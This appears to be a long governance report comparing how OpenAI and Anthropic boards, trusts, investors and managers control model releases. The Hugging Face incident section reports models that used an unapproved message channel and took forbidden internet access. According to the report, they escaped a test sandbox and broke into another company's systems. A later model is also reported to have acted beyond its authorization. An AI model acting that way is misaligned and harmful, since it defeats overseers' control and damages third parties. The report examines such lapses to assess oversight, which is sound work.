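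Taylor's testimony in the Musk case gives the critics some support. Not For Private Gain quotes him describing the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so it would be unfair to read this as a full account of the Foundation's role. But it suggests that Taylor, who chairs both boards, sees safety mainly as the company's job.

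### Anthropic's separate trustees

None of the Trust's members is a director of Anthropic. If a simple majority of trustees is enough, three of the four in office in October 2026 could replace the directors the Trust elects, and none of them would be voting on their own seat. But because they don't sit on the board, the trustees routinely see less of the company's plans than OpenAI's shared directors do.

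The trustees' membership is separate, but they still have ties to management because Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and told Stokel-Walker that it could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

In a smaller overlap, Daniela Amodei is part of Anthropic's management and also sits on its nominating and governance committee, which helps choose the directors who supervise management. Such committees usually recommend board candidates, and her influence is probably greatest over the three seats that the Trust does not fill. OpenAI's rules are stricter because the California memorandum allows only independent directors on the equivalent committee, which excludes Altman.

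## Who decides whether a model is released

Managers make the formal decision to release a model at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can overrule OpenAI's managers and halt a release directly. No published document gives Anthropic's Trust that power, so it has to rely on the directors it elects.

### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It sets levels for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

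OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. According to Stokel-Walker, the final decision belongs to Altman, as chief executive, or a designated substitute. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees these decisions and can intervene.

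If the advisory group wants to hold a model back until engineers have fixed a weakness, Altman can reject its advice, and OpenAI will then release the model unless the committee stops it. The committee therefore needs to learn about the disagreement before the release.

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the framework in September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework did not mention that the committee can require safeguards or stop a release, so an employee relying on it would have underestimated the committee's power.

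OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It mainly covers released models, but also some internal models that might evade oversight. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first policy. The framework omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and it does not make the advisory group responsible for judging whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it breaks the newer policy. If managers broke a stronger promise that appears only in the older policy, the committee would be the main body able to stop them.

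People outside the company can also slow a release. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer.

### What the committee can require

Under the restructuring agreements, the committee oversees how OpenAI Group handles safety and security when it develops and releases models. The committee can require specific safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

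These powers are supposed to rest on a contract that gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or the Foundation board's resolution setting out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked for both.

The committee's power over releases depends heavily on the wording of the contract. If managers need the committee's consent before each major release, a committee that lacks information can delay the release by waiting. If the committee only has a right to object, managers can release the model while it is still asking questions. A right to object would be much weaker in practice, especially for part-time directors.

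### The duty to consider only the mission

Directors of a PBC must usually balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain calls this the most important concession that the attorneys general obtained.

Suppose a three-month delay would make a serious accident less likely but cost OpenAI $3 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary PBC could reject the delay as too expensive for shareholders, but OpenAI Group's directors would have to decide which choice was better for humanity.

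The rule doesn't guarantee a cautious answer. A director could sincerely argue that the $3 billion would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Both arguments are about the mission, but they support the choice that also serves shareholders' interests. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a director who made them was thinking about the mission.

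The rule also applies to directors, but a manager without a board seat may be the one who approves a release. The rule would then seem to affect the release only if the board took up the matter.

OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue, which is the bigger uncertainty. That definition determines when directors must ignore profit and when the committee has a right of approval. Releasing a model that can break into computer systems surely counts. Other cases are less clear, such as OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it. The campaign also mentions a rumor that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. Managers could describe using that technique as ordinary engineering, and if they decide what counts as a safety issue, they control when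 the committee's rights apply.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

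This sworn testimony shows that the committee can affect when a model is released. The requests for information may matter more than the two formal ones. If a release has to wait for the committee's final review, directors can delay it by saying they don't yet know enough, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

But Kolter described the committee as making requests, even though it can give orders. Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its authority. Some of the delays may predate the restructuring, since the committee already existed in 2024. They may also have lasted only a few days.

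Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because the committee has asked only for delays they didn't mind. To tell which, outsiders would need a record of a case in which the committee refused to allow a release, management objected, and the company obeyed the committee anyway, but no such case is public.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it had been testing for hacking ability had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Not For Private Gain's review and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe the main events.

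| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw a model exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and found cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4–5 | The models' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders of the response did not know about the message channel |
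| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after making repairs |
| July 11–12 | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face's announcement |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's staff had two clear chances to stop the tests before the break-in. On June 27, the people responding to the activity let the test continue. In July, someone allowed testing to resume while the team that had seen the warning signs in May and the leaders handling the crash knew different parts of what had happened. In its August post, OpenAI did not identify who approved the restart. It promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that its staff had not been sure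 who had that authority.

The committee's role before the break-in is unknown. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. After the break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its disclosure that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident and that staff were regularly briefing it on new controls.

If nobody told the committee about the events of May and June, the company's reporting had failed, and the committee could not use its formal powers. More staff and better reporting would help with that. If the committee did know and let the tests go on, it misjudged the danger, which would be a reason to doubt the directors themselves.

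The power to halt a release would not have prevented the incident in either case, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee also oversees model development, but without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether the committee could have ordered OpenAI to stop a test.

Part-time directors can't reasonably be expected to follow individual tests from day to day, but they could have asked which internal tests OpenAI was monitoring. The company already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI later estimated that the version it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. A committee that reviews safety practices might have found the gap in monitoring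 before the incident if it had known to look for it.

Finding such gaps takes people with time and technical knowledge. The committee has no known staff of its own, and Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish figures for the committee's funding, personnel and access to the company's technology. The committee may have help that the public can't see, since OpenAI keeps the agreement on support for the Foundation private.

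A committee without its own staff depends on the company's safety teams, which were also changing. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

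OpenAI paused major work twice in the following months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, and according to Not For Private Gain it restarted two days later.

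On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI had not kept its promise to add safeguards for that level to the Preparedness Framework before any model reached it. Managers were therefore choosing Astra's safeguards as they went along, and the committee had no published standard for judging those safeguards.

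The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that a research model had gained limited internet access.

During this pause OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", meaning that it sometimes did things it had no permission to do (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

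These decisions delayed valuable work, so they are good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. They are weaker evidence of the Foundation's control. OpenAI presented them as the company's own choices, and managers who pause voluntarily can also decide when to resume. The committee's part in the decisions is unclear.

The new rules mostly give the power to halt work to people and systems inside OpenAI, so an engineer on duty now has more practical power than any director to stop a test that goes wrong. Since August, staff who receive the most severe alerts have had to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the November rules, the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

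The November rules also require a review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before its release. OpenAI is working toward safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, offers only initial guidelines for them. The Hugging Face incident happened during research, before either review would have applied, so the internet ban and the halt system are more likely to prevent a repeat. The reviews matter more for who controls a release, but only if the reviewers can block one that the chief executive wants.

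Outside evaluators may make it harder for managers to control what the committee learns. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. If their findings reach the committee directly, its members will no longer have to rely entirely on the people whose decisions they are reviewing.

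### Who approves a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2024 version left the release decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of applying the policy. They had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer that year, is another of the seven co-founders behind the Class F share.

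Under the current policy, management still decides whether to release a model, but the Trust has gained more ways to check those decisions. The trustees receive regular safety briefings, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and approve the reviewers. Ignoring a damning review would embarrass Anthropic, but none of these rights lets the trustees refuse a release.

Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust's right to advance notice of certain key actions is in Anthropic's charter. This makes it more secure, because managers can't remove it just by revising a safety policy. But it may not cover an ordinary release. The rule on transferring a capable model to someone else might not apply, because most customers use Claude without receiving a copy of the model.

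Popular AI reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it gave investors before its share sale, states that the Trust and its trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. This fits Anthropic's description of the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders.

Anthropic's board could overrule management, but it is not clear that anyone has to consult the board before releasing a model. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. The law professor Kevin Frazier told him that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" that the decision go to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee. Unlike OpenAI's committee, it is part of the company's own board, and its members can weigh shareholders' financial interests even on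 questions of safety.

If the Trust fills all four of its board seats, those four directors could pass a resolution requiring the board's approval to release any model above a certain level of capability. That would give the Trust's appointees a real say over releases without changing the charter, but competition could make them reluctant to use it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow the development of advanced AI only as part of an industry-wide effort. Directors who agreed with that would probably not hold back a model for long while competitors were selling similar ones.

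Trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the initial release of its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking. If so, they were involved before an important release, and managers listened to them. But managers had their own reasons to be careful with such a model and might have limited the release anyway. As with Kolter's two requests, there is no public sign that management wanted to do anything else.

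## What investors and computing suppliers can demand

A board can hold back a model only if the company can still pay its bills. OpenAI and Anthropic spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training and running their models, and they get much of the money and most of the computing power from a few larger companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. None of these companies has the right to choose most of either developer's directors. They could still have effective control if the directors can't refuse their demands without losing money or computing power the developer needs.

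### The case that whoever pays is in charge

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organizations tend to comply with whoever supplies what they need. A supplier has the most power when the organization can't survive without the resource, the supplier can decide who gets it, and few others offer it.

Computing for frontier AI seems to fit this description. A developer without enough chips can't train its next model or serve its existing customers, and few companies can supply chips on the necessary scale. Those companies also influence the developer in other ways. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners,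 and competitors".

If this argument is right, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust have rights that they can't use without risking funding the company needs. A director who wants to delay a model has to consider whether the largest investor will withhold its next payment. The director may vote for release even if no one has made a threat, and there would be no record of the investor's influence.

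### How a payer gets its way

Investors' contracts usually list things the company can't do without their consent, such as selling the business or creating shares that rank ahead of theirs. Each veto is narrow, but an investor can trade its consent for something unrelated. For example, a company that needs an investor's consent to restructure may have to offer that investor a longer technology license. Information rights, such as access to accounts and budgets, help the investor judge when the company is short of cash and likely to give in.

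An investor can also promise a large sum and pay most of it only when the company meets a condition. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), the economists Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied 213 venture capital investments and found that investors often tied later payments to performance and tended to gain control of the board if the company did badly. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have used conditional payments, but they have no known right to take control of the board if the company does badly.

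An investor with a license to the developer's technology loses less by walking away, because it can keep selling the models after a quarrel. If the license is exclusive, the investor can also limit whom the developer works with. A computing supplier can pressure a developer by delivering late or giving its own products priority.

Finally, an investor can refuse to join the next funding round. The strength of this threat depends on the company's next-best offer. If one investor wants 4% of the company and a say over its products, and another will pay the same amount for 5% and no say, the existing owners give up an extra 1% of the company by turning down the first. If there is no second investor, they could lose the whole business by doing so.

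### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft has had most of these means of influence at some point. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave the most detailed public account of them in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), but the published version leaves out many terms as commercial secrets. The two companies have since revised their agreement twice.

| Agreement | Computing | License to OpenAI's technology | Revenue sharing |
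| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | Exclusive, but excludes AGI | Each company pays the other |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on most new capacity and stays exclusive for OpenAI's service for software developers | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up first refusal; OpenAI promises to buy $250 billion of its cloud services | Runs to 2032 and includes models developed after AGI | OpenAI's payments last until an expert panel confirms AGI |
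| April 2026 | OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, but they normally launch first on Microsoft's | Runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a total cap |

Microsoft has always had weak rights over the board. Agreements from 2019 and 2021 let it appoint a director to the nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. In December 2023, after helping Altman return as chief executive, Microsoft gained the right to send a nonvoting observer to the nonprofit's board. It gave up that right in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

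Microsoft's stake in OpenAI Group is now probably about 23%. Microsoft has accounted for the stake as giving it significant influence, not control, so it includes part of OpenAI's losses in its results. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, those losses cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion.

The April 2026 revision followed a dispute over exclusivity. OpenAI had made a $50 billion deal with Amazon, and Microsoft was considering suing both companies, according to a Financial Times report described by Quartz (2026). OpenAI's head of revenue had also complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership made it harder to reach business customers. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would give up its exclusive rights. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resells, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*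 (2026) explains. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress.

Microsoft's contract therefore had some value, but it did not stop OpenAI from taking a competitor's money. The license is probably Microsoft's most important remaining right. The published summary of the April terms does not make clear whether Microsoft could still get a model whose release the Safety and Security Committee had halted. The October 2025 announcement mentioned "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI but did not define them.

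### Why British and European officials found influence but not control

The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023 because of Microsoft's possible role in Altman's return. Microsoft admitted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA examined whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, the power to determine a company's commercial policy.

OpenAI first told the CMA's inquiry that Microsoft did not even have material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's leverage over five "critical inputs", which the published decision does not name. OpenAI was renegotiating its computing contract around this time, so it had a reason to emphasize Microsoft's power. But the CMA also had both companies' internal documents, and it found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence.

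In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft's control of computing also limited OpenAI's work with companies that used other clouds. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights to gain more influence during the planned restructuring. The CMA redacted the right in its decision but called it a financial investor protection, so it may have been a veto.

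Other evidence suggested that OpenAI could act independently. It chose its own research and models, sold a version of ChatGPT to businesses that were already Microsoft's customers, and made a deal with Apple. It also raised money from new investors and got a credit line from banks. In January 2025, Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply computing. The CMA concluded in March that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but that it could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. Because Microsoft's level of control had not risen, the CMA had no power to review the partnership as a merger.

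The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the government's demand for economic growth had left the CMA "defanged", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*. The CMA's reasons seem adequate for the partnership as it stood in March 2025, but they are less reassuring about 2023. The law firm Macfarlanes noted that important parts of the partnership changed during the 15-month inquiry, and the CMA relied particularly on recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. The CMA did not decide whether Microsoft had control before those changes.

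The European Commission reached a similar conclusion. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the Commission had found that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI "on a lasting basis". EU merger rules require a lasting change of control, so help in one crisis would not be enough. The Commission continued to look at the separate legal question of whether the exclusive terms harmed competitors.

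Both authorities were concerned with competition, and neither tried to find out whether Microsoft could have made OpenAI release a model that its board wanted to hold back.

### Money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

Investors made their most direct attempt to change OpenAI's structure through two funding rounds:

- In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Press reports said that investors could ask for their money back, or have it treated as debt, if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years.
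- In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. It could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

OpenAI met both deadlines. The investors got ordinary shares, and their returns were no longer capped. The nonprofit kept control, and the investors gained only a limited power to remove directors and no right to appoint them. SoftBank still completed its investment in December 2025.

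It is hard to tell how much the investors' conditions achieved, because Altman also wanted to remove the profit caps. The conditions may have strengthened his position, since he could warn state officials that blocking the restructuring would cost OpenAI tens of billions of dollars. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had no money in the company, secured powers for the safety committee and the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. These officials had more influence over legal control than the investors, who pressed successfully for economic rights.

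Up to $35 billion of Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI may depend on the company going public, but Altman still put off the share sale until 2027.

### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon and Google own much of Anthropic but have almost no votes, because they hold mainly its Class N shares. Before its public share sale, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock afterward and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes. Together, the two would have a claim on about 28% of the company's profits.

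Google's contract also caps its stake in Anthropic at 15%, according to court documents reported by Fortune (2026). Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Class N shares alongside the public sale. If the purchase would have taken it over a contractual ownership limit, presumably the same one, Google would have bought fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note. Google can therefore keep funding Anthropic without exceeding the limit.

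Google and Amazon have more influence over Anthropic through loans and conditional payments than through their shares. In April 2026, Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 in notes that convert into non-voting stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that lets it borrow more as Amazon delivers more computing capacity.

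The CMA examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. It cleared Amazon's in September because Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any relevant market was below 25%. It did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence. In November it found that Google did not have material influence, because Google's shares carried no votes and Anthropic remained free to buy computing and distribute its models elsewhere.

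Those decisions are a poor guide to 2026. Anthropic's revenue has grown so much that its UK sales are almost certainly high enough to meet the sales test. Google's investment and computing contract are also far larger. But the CMA normally has only four months after a completed deal becomes public to open a full investigation, so it would probably need a new transaction to examine.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

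In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) compared Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI to Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency had used its legal powers to demand documents from all five companies. The staff found that the cloud companies had received large financial stakes, shares of revenue, and various rights to be consulted, to exercise some control, or to restrict the developer's dealings with others.

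The report also described how investors got some of their money back by requiring developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investors' own cloud services. If a cloud company invests $1 billion and the developer must spend $600 million of it on that company's computing, the investor gets $1 billion of shares for a net payment of $400 million, before the cost of providing the service. The developer has only $400 million to spend as it likes.

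FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, and could give the cloud companies technical and business information that their competitors lacked. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The findings support the view that these investors get more than an ordinary shareholder would, but a right to be consulted gives an investor much less control than a right to decide.

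### Anthropic's computing bills

By November 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay $900.9 billion under purchase contracts and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. That is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion.

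*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts that Anthropic owes its three main cloud suppliers even if it uses less computing than those amounts cover.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less, and can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
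| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can use less or leave with little notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In the first nine months of 2026, 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, where the cloud company bills the customer, takes a fee and passes on the rest.

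These bills put pressure on management without giving Amazon or Google any right to make decisions. An executive considering whether to delay a model knows the payments will continue during the delay, which favors an early release even if every supplier would be happy to wait.

However, Anthropic could afford to delay a model's release briefly. If the delay cost it a fifth of its revenue for a quarter, it would lose about $3.4 billion. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

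### Why suppliers may not carry out a threat

A supplier that cut off Anthropic would also hurt itself. Fortune valued Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly $135 billion in June 2026. By Sean's calculation, Amazon's minimum contract with Anthropic makes up about 19% of the future revenue that Amazon's cloud customers have promised. Microsoft relies even more on OpenAI, which accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in contracted future revenue that Microsoft reported in January 2026.

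Long contracts also limit suppliers' freedom. Amazon can't lawfully refuse to deliver capacity it has promised because it dislikes a decision by Anthropic's board. It could deliver late and argue about the reason. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs". But a supplier in breach could owe damages and would alarm its other customers.

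SpaceX can withdraw more easily. It owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, and has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. According to PitchBook (2026), either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. That is only two to four weeks of its third-quarter revenue, but the estimate assumes that enough spare chips exist elsewhere, which may not be true when every developer wants more.

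Anthropic has tried to avoid depending on any one company. It spent years building software that divides work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Under a project called Anthropic Direct, it also plans to lease data centers through partners who will run them. This reduces its dependence on the large cloud companies but adds creditors and about $125 billion in rent over five years. The chipmaker Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion in financing.

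Anthropic's cash is a better defense in the short term. Mowshowitz noted in October that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The public share sale then raised $81.3 billion, nearly all of which went to the company. A single investor that refused to provide more money would not now endanger Anthropic.

### When influence becomes control

Investors or computing suppliers can dictate what a company does only if it can't replace their money or computing in time, and they are free to withhold it and can bear the cost of doing so. If the company has another supplier or enough cash to wait, they can make a decision more expensive but can't dictate it. A veto also usually gives only influence, because the power to block a sale doesn't include the power to choose a strategy.

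Microsoft came closest to controlling OpenAI in 2023, when it was OpenAI's largest funder, exclusive computing supplier and exclusive technology licensee. OpenAI could not have quickly replaced Microsoft in all three roles. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had taken large investments from Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia and could sell through any cloud. Microsoft still has considerable influence, but it could not by itself force OpenAI to release a model.

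No single company has a comparable position at Anthropic. Amazon and Google together might, but they compete with each other, and an agreement between them to withhold computing would risk an antitrust case.

The balance would change if Anthropic's growth stopped. Its commitments before the end of 2030 come to $451.6 billion. At the third-quarter rate, it would earn about $288 billion over those 51 months, and it has roughly $210 billion in cash and investments, including the proceeds of the share sale. That leaves less than $50 billion for salaries, taxes and all other expenses. The commitments exclude further Google capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Sean estimates at $125 billion to $150 billion. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the worst tenth of the outcomes it considers possible, so the company does not expect slow growth to leave it unable to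 meet its commitments.

Creditors can gain control of a company in financial trouble without holding any votes. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012), Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi found that American companies cut investment and borrowing after breaking the terms of their loans, and that their chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs. If Anthropic needed emergency money, the Trust would still elect most of the board, but lenders could make new funding depend on the board's decisions.

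## Managers, staff and the removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

Directors rely on managers for information and to run the business, so managers can influence the board all the time, whereas lenders can usually tell it what to do only in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then agreed four days later to take him back.

### Why managers can control a company they don't own

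Most directors of large companies have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Managers work on the business every day and know far more about it. They also write most of the papers for board meetings, so they largely decide which options the directors see. Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model in May, but some engineers want to keep testing it until August. The chief executive could ask the board to choose between May 1 and May 15, and the directors would choose a date without learning that anyone had proposed August.

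A manager can also leave a decision off the agenda. OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, according to testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported by GeekWire. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner was less surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board complained about the lack of communication, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust*.

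Altman replied that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about this release. He may have thought it was too minor to mention. Even so, the directors had no chance to discuss what became OpenAI's most important product before it was released to the public.

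Managers also have power if staff would follow them out of the company, because a board can dismiss a chief executive but can't make engineers stay. This matters more at an AI developer than at most companies, because relatively few people know how to build the best models and competitors are eager to hire them.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The two correspond closely to legal and effective control. They used a model to explain how a manager can have real authority even though the board can overrule any proposal.

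A board and a manager can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates them, and at least one would be very bad for each side, so neither wants to pick at random. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the manager does so with probability *e*. There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability *E*, the board is informed and chooses its own favorite project, whatever the manager wants.
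- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the manager is informed. The manager proposes his or her own favorite, and the board approves it because it can't identify anything better.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither is informed and nothing happens.

Suppose, for illustration, that *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9. The board chooses the project itself 20% of the time, it adopts the manager's proposal 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and nothing happens in the remaining 8%. The manager therefore effectively makes most of the decisions, even though the board has the right to make all of them.

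How much the board loses from this depends on how similar its aims are to the manager's. Let *B* be the value to the board of its favorite project, and let *α* be the fraction of that value it gets on average from the manager's favorite. Before subtracting the cost of its own investigations, the board can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. If *B* is 100 and *α* is 0.5, this is 20 + 36 = 56. If *α* is 0.9, it rises to about 85, and the board loses little by trusting the manager.

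The board could investigate more, but managers who expect to be overruled have less reason to develop proposals. If the board raised *E* to 0.4 and the manager's *e* stayed at 0.9, the board's expected benefit would rise from 56 to 67. If *e* fell to 0.5 in response, the benefit would instead fall to 55. Aghion and Tirole therefore think a board can sensibly stay somewhat uninformed. This argument is weaker for a board whose purpose is to restrain a company, since the manager's initiative may be what it needs to restrain.

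In the model, a manager gains from sharing background information with the board only if *β*, the fraction of the manager's maximum benefit that he or she gets from the board's favorite project, is greater than *e*. If *e* is 0.9, the board's favorite must be worth more than 90% as much to the manager as the manager's own. A manager who already knows which project to propose has little reason to help the board find another one.

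Aghion and Tirole found that managers gain real authority when the board has too much to oversee or when decisions are urgent. Both conditions are common at AI developers, whose part-time directors oversee companies that release new models every few months.

The model fits the release of ChatGPT well, but it can't explain why Altman came back. In the model, an informed board always gets its way. OpenAI's directors believed they knew enough to overrule their chief executive and did so, but their decision didn't last. The threat to quit was decisive in November 2023, but the basic version of the model leaves out quitting because the board's choice never leaves the manager worse off than doing nothing.

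### How the board reached its decision

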